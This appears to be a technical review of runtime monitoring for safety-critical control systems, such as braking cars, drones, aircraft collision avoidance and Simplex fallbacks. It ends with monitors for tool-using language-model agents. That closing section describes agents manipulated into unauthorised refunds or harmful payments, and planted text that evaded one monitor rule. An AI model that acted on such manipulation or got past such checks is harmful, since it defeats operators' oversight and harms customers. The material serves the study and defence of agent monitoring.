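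A larger test covered 925 combinations of environment, error and model. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 148 combinations where the model was correct. In the others, an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm in about 210,000 runs. The monitor built by Kurečka and colleagues, which combines 300 betting rules, missed 5% of these. A version that used scoring rules missed 15.8%, and one with separate estimates for each state missed 21.5%. On the windy grids, adding the agent's position nearly doubled the number of runs in which their monitor detected the error. A poor choice of information can't cause extra false alarms, but whoever sets up the monitor still has to guess what the error might depend on.

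### When the monitor can't see the state

Most of these tests assume that the monitor observes the plant's true state, but sensor noise breaks that assumption. If a position reading is 3 cm too high, this step's residual is also 3 cm too high. The reference then restarts from the wrong position, which makes the next residual 3 cm too low. The residuals are therefore not independent, even though the reference describes the car correctly.

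A hidden Markov model describes such a system with two sets of probabilities, one for how the hidden state changes and one for what the sensors report in each state. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn interval versions of these models from simulated runs. Their monitor then estimates the chance that the system will break a safety rule within a set number of steps. It uses the highest risk that any model within the intervals permits, so its estimates are cautious. In one benchmark, an aircraft approaches a runway that vehicles are crossing, and the monitor receives only noisy estimates of the vehicles' positions.

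The learning method starts with wide intervals and narrows them as data arrive. Suppose the interval for one transition runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the method gives this starting guess the weight of 10 observations. If the simulation then visits the state 90 times and makes the transition 27 times, the new limits are:

```
lower limit = (10 × 0.1 + 27) / (10 + 90) = 0.28
upper limit = (10 × 0.9 + 27) / (10 + 90) = 0.36
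```

After only two visits and one such transition, the interval would still run from 0.17 to 0.83. Rarely visited states therefore keep wide intervals and high risk estimates. If the observed frequencies fall outside the old intervals, the method gives the old intervals less weight. To save data, it draws extra simulated runs from the areas where the risk estimate is least certain.

In a benchmark with two robots, a monitor based on an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces. The interval version almost always overestimated it. Across the benchmarks, the interval version's false-alarm rate stayed close to that of an ideal monitor that knew the true model. It took 20 milliseconds per estimate instead of 1.8 on a similar benchmark, which is still fast enough for a car that makes a decision every half-second.

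The caution depends on the model having the right states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the variables from the learner, the guarantees no longer applied, and in a snakes-and-ladders test the interval monitor also underestimated some risks. On the larger airport benchmarks, every method either gave estimates far from the ideal ones or didn't finish learning within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues suspect this is partly because collisions were rare in the simulated runs.

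### Comparing whole runs

Simulation also makes it possible to run two random systems many times and compare their complete traces. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a conformance relation for such systems. Two systems are (ε, δ)-conformant if, given the same input, the distance between their traces is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The distance can be the largest gap between the traces at any moment.

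To estimate ε, engineers run both systems repeatedly, measure the distance for each pair of runs and sort the results. With 700 pairs and δ = 5%, the estimate is the 666th smallest distance. The definition lets safety margins carry over from one system to the other. If the two systems are (ε, 5%)-conformant and the first obeys a rule with a margin of at least c in 95% of runs, the second obeys it with a margin of at least c − ε in at least 90% of runs.

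Qin and colleagues applied this to two learned lane-keeping controllers on a 180-degree turn in CARLA, a driving simulator. The rule limited the car's distance from the lane's centre to 2.25, and ε came out at 1.88, which is too large to be useful. The runs started up to 1 away from the centre, so a guaranteed margin for the first controller could hardly exceed 1.3, and subtracting 1.88 makes it negative. The definition worked as intended, but the two controllers drive too differently for evidence that one is safe to show that the other is.

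The relation can also fail to hold between identical systems when both are noisy. Suppose two identical cars each stop at a random point, with every point in a 1 m stretch equally likely. The chance that they stop within 10 cm of each other is only 19%. Measures that compare the distributions directly would show no difference between these cars, but they can show a large difference between cars that behave almost identically. If one car always stops at 0.850 m and the other always at 0.851 m, their distributions don't overlap, and a common measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite. Qin and colleagues chose the distance between traces because safety rules usually concern positions and speeds.

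A single ε for the whole run also sets the same tolerance for gentle and violent manoeuvres. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead lets the permitted gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator depend on the state and action. A controller designed with the simple model can then allow for a larger gap where the model is less accurate.

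### Plants that change and events that seldom happen

A monitor that has checked a correct model for a long time may react slowly when the plant changes. Suppose the row of cells has no wind for the first 1,000 steps and the agent always tries to move right. The bet that pays 1.1 or 0.4 loses money over this period. If the wind then starts, the bet needs nearly 3,600 steps to recover its losses and reach 20 units, instead of 67. A running average can also react slowly, because a thousand good scores dilute the bad ones that follow.

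*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that can open new betting accounts during the run. If a new account receives a thousandth of the original money when the wind starts, the monitor can raise the alarm after about 220 steps. These monitors check certificates, which are functions of the state that should fall by a certain amount on average at each step. For a robot on its way to a target, the certificate can be the remaining distance. The robot may slip back on one step in four and still satisfy the condition, so a single slip does not show that the condition has been violated.

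In their example, the robot spends about 600 steps on flat ground before it reaches a slope where it slips more often. By then, a betting strategy that weights all past steps equally mostly reflects the flat ground, where the predictions held. In tests, strategies that favour recent steps and nearby states detected such local violations better. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies similar tests to learned certificates that are meant to keep a system away from unsafe states. One test involves a vision-language-action policy, a network that controls a robot from images and written instructions.

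Better bets can't make up for a lack of events. Suppose the reference puts the chance of a brake failure at one in a million per step, and the true chance is one in 100,000. The fastest-growing bet multiplies the money by about 10 at each failure and loses a little at every other step, so it can't reach 20 units before the second failure, which takes about 28 hours of driving on average at two steps a second. Engineers who want an earlier warning have to monitor something that happens more often and tends to precede a failure, such as a drop in brake pressure.

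## What the system does when a check fails

A warning such as falling brake pressure is useful only if it comes while the car can still stop. The car in the earlier highway example needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s when it brakes at 5 m/s². Suppose it is heading for a stationary obstacle at that speed, and a monitor correctly raises the alarm 20 m from the obstacle, one second before the car would hit it. Even if the car brakes at once, it still hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

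Some plants leave even less room for correction. An artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes, can switch off its pump but can't remove insulin it has already delivered. So a monitor has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

### The recoverable set

How late is too late depends on the fallback controller. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe if it takes over immediately. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set of states with two properties:

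- No state in the set is unsafe.
- From any state in the set, one step under the fallback controller leads to another state in the set.

If the fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², a car at speed v is in the recoverable set when the obstacle is more than v²/10 metres away. A gentler fallback has a smaller recoverable set because the car needs more distance to stop. From 20 m/s, it needs 100 m when braking at 2 m/s², compared with 40 m at 5 m/s².

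A monitor that waits until the car leaves the recoverable set is one step too late. Suppose the controller decides every 0.5 s and the obstacle is 42 m away. The car can still stop, but if it keeps its speed until the next decision, the obstacle is only 32 m away, and a car that brakes from there hits it at about 9 m/s. The monitor should therefore accept an action only if, after one more control period, the fallback controller can still keep the plant safe. For an acceleration a, a control period T and a braking rate b:

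```
speed after one period:      v' = v + aT
distance after one period:   d' = d − vT − aT²/2
accept the action if         d' > v'² / (2b)
```

This is the condition for following another car from an earlier section, with the car ahead standing still. At 20 m/s and 52 m from the obstacle, it gives:

| Action | Distance left after 0.5 s | Distance then needed to stop | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
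| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 41.75 m | 44.1 m | No |
| Keep the same speed | 42 m | 40 m | Yes |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 42.6 m | 30.6 m | Yes |

If the car keeps its speed, the monitor rejects the same action at the next decision, 42 m from the obstacle. The fallback controller then brakes and stops the car with 2 m to spare.

Every accepted action ends in a recoverable state, so the fallback controller can always take over at the next step, whatever the learned controller proposes. This argument depends on the braking rate, the distance reading and the timing, but not on how the learned controller works. If the check takes 0.2 s, the car travels another 4 m during the check, and the rule has to allow for that distance.

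### Switching to the fallback and back

The Simplex architecture implements this rule with three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. A learned controller fits the first role well. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers on running systems.

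In early versions, the high-performance controller stayed off after a failed check until a person turned it back on. That is safe, but a delivery robot would lose its learned controller at the first mistake. Phan and colleagues add conditions for handing control back. At a minimum, the learned controller's next action must pass the check, but they recommend a stricter condition because control could otherwise switch back and forth at every step. The decision module can simulate the learned controller for several steps and hand back control only if every check would pass, or it can wait until the plant is well inside the recoverable set.

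They use the second condition for a simulated rover that has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and makes a decision every 0.1 s. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. That distance allows 0.2 m for braking, 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for anything that sticks out between two sensor beams. The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The rover needs five steps to cover the extra 0.4 m, so it can't fail the check again straight away.

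A system can also correct an action instead of switching controllers. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe a filter that passes safe commands and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. In the table above, it would reduce the acceleration from 2 to about 0.9 m/s² instead of braking. But sometimes no available command meets all the constraints. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) shows in simulations that this can happen when a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) can't accelerate hard enough.

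### Three ways to look ahead

For the braking car, a simple formula shows whether the fallback will succeed. No such formula exists for a drone flying between trees, so the decision module has to predict what will happen. It can simulate one future, compute all the states the drone could reach, or use conformal prediction, which adds a margin based on past errors to a prediction.

| | Simulating one future | Computing all reachable states | Conformal prediction |
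|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Current state, simulator, fallback controller | Possible current states, plant equations, the network's weights | A predictor and its errors in similar past cases |
| Computing time | One short simulation per fallback | Often close to the limit for live use | Very little during the run |
| Guarantee | The simulated future is safe | Every future the model allows is safe, up to a time limit | Errors exceed the margin at no more than a chosen rate |
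| Main failure | The plant behaves differently | The computed region grows too large, so safe actions fail | New cases differ from past ones |

**Simulating one future.** The decision module simulates the proposed action for one control period, then simulates the fallback controller until the plant reaches a state where it can safely remain. For a drone, *FastBridge* (2026) defines this state as hovering clear of all obstacles. A simulation that ends earlier does not show that the action is safe. For example, a car braking from 20 m/s may still be moving at 10 m/s after two seconds.

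A simulation also checks only certain moments. If checks are 0.1 s apart, a drone flying at 10 m/s moves 1 m between them, so it could pass through a thin wall undetected. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) points out that stricter limits at the checked moments can cover these gaps.

Simulation takes little enough compute that a system can try several fallbacks at once. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) reports two flights in which a quadrotor did this, one with 10 moving obstacles and one with 12. At one point the quadrotor selected a fallback that made it climb. It reached 11 waypoints in each flight. The obstacles were virtual, and the software received their positions and velocities directly, so the flights did not test how well the drone detects obstacles.

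To compute all reachable states, the program starts with every state the plant might be in and finds a region that is certain to contain every possible next state. It repeats this for a set number of steps. If none of these regions touches an obstacle, a collision within that time is impossible under the model.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tested this on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. They trained a network to turn left using 100 demonstrations without obstacles, then put obstacles in its path. Every 0.2 s, a program computed the region the robot might enter over the next 10 steps if the network steered it. If that region touched an obstacle, a conventional controller steered around the obstacle until the network's path was clear again. This worked with single and multiple obstacles.

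Looking 30 steps ahead instead of 10 raised the fallback controller's share of the driving time from 27% to 32% and lengthened the trip from 78 s to about 89 s. This is partly because the computed region includes states the robot can't reach, and this excess grows with every step. With 15 steps, the calculation already took 0.26 s, longer than the time between checks. Yang and colleagues assumed that the fallback controller was safe but did not prove it.

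**Conformal prediction.** Suppose a program predicts the car's distance from an obstacle half a second ahead, and engineers have recorded how far it overestimated that distance in 99 past cases. The 95th smallest of these errors is 1.5 m. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, the new error will be at most 1.5 m with at least 95% probability. The decision module can therefore subtract 1.5 m from each prediction. In the example above, keeping the same speed would leave 40.5 m instead of 42 m, which is just enough.

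For N past errors and a permitted miss rate ε, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. This works for any predictor, including a neural network, but very low miss rates require a lot of data. For example, a rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 past errors. As with the cut-offs in the previous section, the rate applies to each prediction, not to the whole drive.

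In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed such a monitor for test pilots, who fly aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre with many possible aircraft and collected 50 runs in which the sideways acceleration exceeded a limit. The monitor uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, then checks whether that state is closer to the unsafe examples or to the safe ones. They built the monitor from ten different sets of data and tested it on 500 simulated runs. The share of unsafe runs without a timely alert stayed below the chosen rate.

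The monitor predicts well, but it gives the pilot very little time to react. Reacting to even a simple signal takes a person about a quarter of a second, and the aircraft then needs time to respond. An earlier alert would require predicting further ahead, which would be less accurate.

The guarantee also fails if conditions change, for example if engineers recorded the past errors on dry roads and it starts to rain. An adaptive version of the method becomes more cautious after every miss and less cautious after every success. With a target of 5%, one miss changes the setting as much as 19 successes, which keeps the long-run miss rate at 5%. But Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* that this version makes the same correction after a near-accident as after a catastrophe. Their version makes a larger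 correction after a more serious violation, and in their experiments it had fewer violations and lower average harm. It still learns from violations only after they happen, so it suits plants that can tolerate a few.

### Interventions and lost performance

A decision module that always chose the fallback controller would prevent nearly all the learned controller's accidents but make the learned controller pointless. A useful test therefore measures how often the fallback intervened and how much that reduced performance, as well as how many violations remained.

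Phan and colleagues ran their rover from 10,000 random starting points in a fixed field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 runs, for an average of about 16 s each. While the fallback drove, the system kept training the network on the actions the network would have taken. Afterwards they tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. The improvement is large, but the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing.

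The clearest measurement of the trade-off comes from a self-driving car. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained a network on 300 hours of human driving. A rule-based layer checked each planned path for collisions, traffic violations and movements the car couldn't make. If a path failed, the layer replaced it with the most similar path that passed. In simulations based on recorded traffic, they counted these events per 1,000 miles:

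| Event | Network alone | Network with fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented 95% of the collisions and made the ride smoother, but the car fell behind the human driver's pace more often. The remaining 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles are far too many for a car without a human supervisor. Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback layer was in control 7.9% of the time. That figure doesn't show how many of the interventions were necessary. Replaying each one in a simulator without the fallback would give an estimate.

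More recent tests on real robots have been small. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a delivery robot on ten obstacle layouts. The best planner without a safety filter succeeded in seven. With the filter, the robot's estimated safety value sometimes fell slightly below zero, which should mean a collision is unavoidable. The robot did not collide, because the filter treated obstacles as larger than they were.

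The US Air Force has flown learned controllers in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Its "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. The Air Current reports that engineers did not change this core system when they installed machine-learning models. One attraction of Simplex is that engineers can replace the learned controller without verifying the monitor again. Pilots on board could also disengage the AI, but Edwards Air Force Base reports that they did not need the safety switch, which reflects well on the AI but provides little evidence about how well a takeover would work. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* describes a later programme that tested rules for keeping an autonomous agent within its operators' limits.

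A vehicle can also avoid every collision and still fail to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

### A table as the reference for a network

The system does not need to look ahead if the reference already contains the right action for every state. Engineers can then work out before deployment where the network agrees with the reference, and use the reference everywhere else. Researchers have developed this approach for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

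ACAS Xu uses a lookup table that scores five options for each combination of distance, angles, speeds, timing and previous advice. The options are no manoeuvre, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Reluplex* (2017) explains that the table needs over 2 GB of memory, while 45 small neural networks trained to imitate it together need less than 3 MB.

The networks match the table least often in states that need a manoeuvre, where agreement matters most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the table. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the states where no manoeuvre was needed, but in only 57% to 70% of those that needed one. An overall average would hide this difference because most states need no manoeuvre. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, such as a weak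 left turn instead of a strong one, but the comparison doesn't separate these from the dangerous ones.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid of a neural network and a lookup table. For one pair of aircraft speeds, they divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, with table entries at the corners. For each box, verification software tried to prove that the network would only give advice that the table gives at one of the corners. If the corners disagree, the reference doesn't specify a single correct answer inside the box, and the network may match any of them. If the proof failed, the table entries for that box stayed in the system. During flight, a small program checks whether the aircraft is in one of these boxes, and uses the table if it is and the network if it isn't. Failed proofs therefore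 increase memory use but don't reduce safety.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built open-source versions for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the table at every table entry and stored the exceptions:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Entries where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
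| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Time per decision on an ordinary processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

Both fit in the memory of current flight computers, and the system needs to make only one decision a second. For climbs and descents, the exceptions cover only about 2% of the entries but make up 99% of the total size.

The combined system matches the table exactly only at the table's entries. Any other state is rounded to the nearest entry. This rounding can matter because the table for turns has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, on average 9 degrees apart. The box proofs by Damour and colleagues also cover the space between entries, but for fewer situations. The real ACAS Xu has many more states than the simplified version, so a complete system would be much larger.

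Boniol and colleagues question whether the network is needed. They converted the tables into decision diagrams, which merge repeated patterns without changing the advice. Each table shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and the diagrams were faster on average than the networks on a desktop computer. The diagrams store only the final advice and not the scores, so they can't yet handle encounters with several aircraft. For encounters with a single aircraft, an exact copy of the reference seems better than a network that needs correcting.

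The diagrams also made it practical to check the tables. Of ten safety properties that researchers had proposed for the networks, four fail in at least one of the five tables. Either the tables contain errors or the properties are too strict. A network that matched one of these tables perfectly would fail the same properties as the table.

### Waymo's validation layer

Commercial self-driving cars divide the work similarly, but companies publish few details. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* stated that its cars have a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer", which verifies the trajectories a generative model produces.

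Waymo does not disclose which rules the validation layer checks, how far ahead it checks, what margins it uses or what the car does when a trajectory fails. It also doesn't report how often trajectories fail or how many rejections are false alarms. The company reports over 100 million fully autonomous miles and more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but these figures are for the whole system and don't show how much the layer contributes.

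It's also unclear how independent the layer is of the model that generates trajectories. Waymo says this model also produces "signals for trajectory validation", but doesn't say whether the layer has its own way of detecting obstacles. If the layer relied on these signals alone, it could miss the same obstacles as the model.

### When the fallback is unsafe

A fallback controller can cause an accident itself or take over in a situation it can't handle. Vitelli and colleagues describe a simulation in which the second happened. The network had steered the car close to the centre line when an oncoming car suddenly changed speed, and the fallback layer could no longer keep a comfortable distance. The layer had let the car leave the recoverable set by accepting the network's earlier paths, because it set no limit on how close the car could get to the line and didn't fully allow for changes in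 what other drivers might do.

The best remedy is to accept only actions from which the fallback has been proved safe, as in the braking example. But a fallback that is safe in only a few states forces the learned controller to stay near them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that has several fallback controllers and computes a safe region for its current situation. The system remained safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

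Sometimes the only available fallback is a learned controller that has not been proven safe. For this case, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when to switch, and applies it again to complete runs to get a statistical bound on the combined system's failure rate.

None of this helps if the learned controller and the fallback share a fault, such as a camera that misses an obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as a reason to use different algorithms or sensors.

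### When control keeps switching

Rapid switching can make a vehicle jerk or wear out its parts. Filters that keep correcting a command near the limit have a similar problem, which Jäger and colleagues call chattering. The gap between the rover's two limits prevents rapid switching, but the rover spends more time under the fallback controller. In tests by Phan and colleagues, the exact size of the gap made little difference.

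A gap doesn't prevent slower cycles. If the network steers towards an obstacle, the fallback takes over, and the network then regains control and steers towards the same obstacle again, the rover may never reach its target. One solution is to retrain the network while the fallback drives. A simpler one is to limit how many times the network can regain control before a person has to investigate.

### When a controller relies on its monitor

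A network trained with a monitor may come to depend on it. Phan and colleagues tested this with a controller that balances a pole. In one version, the system replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and taught the network only from the replacement. In another, it penalised the network for the unrecoverable action and ended the run safely. They trained networks in both ways with two learning algorithms, then tested each network from 1,000 starting points without a fallback. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with penalties never did in runs of 500 steps.

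The difference makes sense, because a network trained only on the corrected actions gets no signal that its own were bad. Training should therefore use the actions the network proposed, even if the plant never carried them out.

Some researchers want to remove the filter after training. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains a network to reproduce the filter's behaviour and then flies small drones without the filter. Over 18 flights, no propeller came within 3 cm of an obstacle. But in one tight layout, the network steered two drones towards each other in a central opening until they touched. A live check on their separation might have prevented the contact.

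If the monitor stays on, engineers should record every action it rejects. Otherwise a new version of the network that proposes ten times as many unsafe actions could look as safe as the old one, until a situation arises that the fallback can't handle.

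## Checking language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "refund $50 to customer 310". A tool call can move money or delete a file, while most of the agent's other text has no direct effect outside the conversation. A monitor can hold each call, compare it with a reference, and release or reject it, much as a decision module does with a car's next command.

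### What a step consists of

For an agent that serves an online shop's customers, a step has three parts: the tool call it proposes, the response of the shop's software, and the state of the shop's database afterwards. A controller monitor can check the call before it runs, and a model monitor can check the response and the new state. Some questions about a step have a much clearer reference than others:

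| Question | Reference | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| May this agent refund $50? | List of permissions and limits | Yes |
| Did an identity check come first? | Rule about the order of calls | Yes, if the trace records both |
| Does the database now show one refund of $50? | Expected state | Yes |
| Was the reply to the customer helpful? | Someone's judgement | No |

The trace needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) notes that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. He adds that blocking calls prevents harm only when every effect passes through a point where the monitor can hold it, a rejection stops the call, and the monitor compares each call with what has actually happened so far. If a customer may receive at most $100 and the agent sends two $60 refunds at the same moment, a monitor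 that checks both against the total before either refund will approve both.

### From written instructions to a solver

Developers often extend agents with skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. The instructions may contain rules, such as "validate the file before you send it", but usually nothing enforces them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built a monitor that does this in four stages:

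1. A collector outside the agent records the tool calls. VIGIL turns each into a typed event with an action, named arguments, a status (success or error) and a shortened output. Reading a file produces the same type of event whether the agent used a shell command or a dedicated tool.
2. A language model translates the skill's instructions into formal rules. It may use only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run, and VIGIL reports any instruction that it can't express in these terms.
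3. Before the next call runs, a solver checks whether each rule is consistent with the recorded events and the proposed call.
4. If a rule and the events contradict each other, the runtime blocks the call and VIGIL names the event at fault. The system can then stop, ask the user or let the agent make a new plan.

Only the second stage uses a language model, so the same events and rules always lead to the same verdict. The rules take a few standard forms. An absence rule forbids an action, a precedence rule allows an action only after another, and a response rule requires a later action. Absence and precedence rules can block a pending call, but the verdict on a response rule such as "send a receipt after every refund" may have to wait until the run ends.

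Suppose the shop's policy is "confirm a customer's identity before you refund them". This is a precedence rule:

```
refund(customer = x)
    only after verify_identity(customer = x) with status "success"
```

The variable x requires both calls to concern the same customer. Suppose customer 204 contacts the shop and talks the agent into refunding someone else's order:

| Event | Action | Customer | Status |
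|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up order | 310 | success |
| 2 | verify_identity | 204 | success |
| 3 | refund | 310 | proposed |

Each call looks normal, and an identity check does come before the refund. For event 3, however, the rule requires at least one of these statements to be true:

```
event 1 is a successful identity check of customer 310
event 2 is a successful identity check of customer 310
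```

Event 1 is not an identity check and event 2 concerns customer 204, so the solver finds a contradiction and VIGIL blocks the refund. A short loop over the earlier events would give the same result here, but the solver handles every form of rule in the same way and identifies the conditions that conflict.

The verdict depends on the trace being complete. If an employee had confirmed customer 310's identity by phone and nobody had logged it, the block would be a false alarm.

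After a request is blocked, the agent may verify the right customer and try again, so the monitor has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. Ferrando gives the example of a rule that nobody may ever request an unapproved action. One rejected request violates this rule permanently, so a system that blocks requests whenever the rule has been violated would reject all later ones, including valid ones. Resetting the monitor would not solve this, because it would also erase the record of successful identity checks. The monitor should instead decide whether the current request is allowed, given the actions completed so far.

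### How well VIGIL detects violations

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with a language model that judged the whole trace and with two systems, Progent and *AgentSpec* (2025), that check calls as the agent proposes them. Progent compiles a policy into a list of permitted calls, and *AgentSpec* lets developers attach checks to particular events.

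| Monitor | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage comes from violations that span several calls. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, its F1 score was less than half a percentage point above the best alternative's. Many of the 152 runs came from a pool that the researchers had screened for skills with an enforceable policy, so the test provides little evidence about vague instructions.

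In one of the missed violations, the skill required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file, but the agent ran a script that did both without the check. The trace showed only that the script had run. This breaks Ferrando's condition that every effect must pass through a point the monitor controls.

Checking a trace took 4.38 seconds on average. Translating the rules took 4.05 seconds of that, and the solver took 0.27. A company could translate the rules once per skill and store the result.

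Li and colleagues also ran published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks 216 times, with dummy programs in place of the external tools. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, of which 34 were real violations. In one, the instructions told the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or outdated, but the agent carried on after the version check did not confirm a suitable version. Because the external tools were dummies, this study shows which calls VIGIL would have blocked, but not what the agents would have done next.

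### What recorded traces leave out

Several research groups have published collections of recorded agent runs, thousands in all, including runs in which someone tries to steer an agent into harmful actions. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked three of these collections, without running any agent, using MonPoly, an existing monitor for rules about the order and timing of events. Each of their five general rules requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out or changing a device's settings.

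The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attack sequences in the STAC collection and 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in another collection, AgentDojo. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), which is far too many for automatic blocking. Three other monitoring programs, one of them formally verified, flagged exactly the same STAC sequences as MonPoly, so MonPoly probably didn't cause the errors.

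The main problem was that none of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo contained an approval, because the user writes one message and the agent then works alone. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore flags every payment, and a list of suspicious keywords would do just as well. The five rules flagged 79% of the harmless banking runs, where paying is a normal part of the job.

Kekatos and colleagues then wrote a banking rule that uses information the traces do contain. It flags a payment only if the recipient has not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging all payments, this reduced the false-alarm rate from 44% to 24% but also lowered the detection rate from 79% to 70%. This comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs, but across all the models in the collection, the rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs.

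A rule like this is only as reliable as the record it uses. The first version of the rule accepted anything formatted like account data, so planted text could make an unknown recipient look familiar. A stricter version accepted only data returned by the agent's own lookups. This stopped the evasion in the tests without changing the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. The two versions give the same results on ordinary runs, so a test without an adversary would not have shown the difference.

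Approvals aren't inherently difficult to record. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires agents to ask before changing anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change.

The traces also lacked timestamps, so nobody could use them to check a rule such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent". On a log written to test this rule, MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected one after 48 hours. Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event record the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source of the data, approval, session, state before, state after, and how far the source can be trusted.

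Checking even a complete trace requires a reliable way to classify calls. An early version of the study identified approvals by searching for "ack", as in "acknowledge", and misclassified unrelated Slack tools because "Slack" contains the same letters. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Better records would not help much in detecting harmful text. Many unsafe runs in the third collection, R-Judge, involve bad advice or leaked private information. The five rules flagged only 24% of the unsafe runs in R-Judge and 16% of the safe ones.

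### Rules, contracts, shields and predictions

An AgentSpec rule specifies a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid, a rule can check whether the target is allowed to get wet and stop the robot if it isn't. A rule can also respond by asking the user, carrying out a fixed action or having the model reconsider.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write each rule as a contract with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee the agent must meet. For example, the assumption might be that the shop's policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that the agent refunds only what the service has authorised. If the service fails, the monitor reports a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

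Blocking a forbidden call may not help an agent finish its task, and some agents keep repeating the call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines blocking with advice. It translates a company's manual into temporal rules and limits on call arguments, then treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines the results. At each step, a program computes which calls would make compliance with the manual impossible and which would bring the task closer to completion. If an agent tries to book a trip too early, it receives the relevant rule and the call it should make first. The shield also prevents the agent from finishing while a required action is outstanding, up to a limit on the number of calls.

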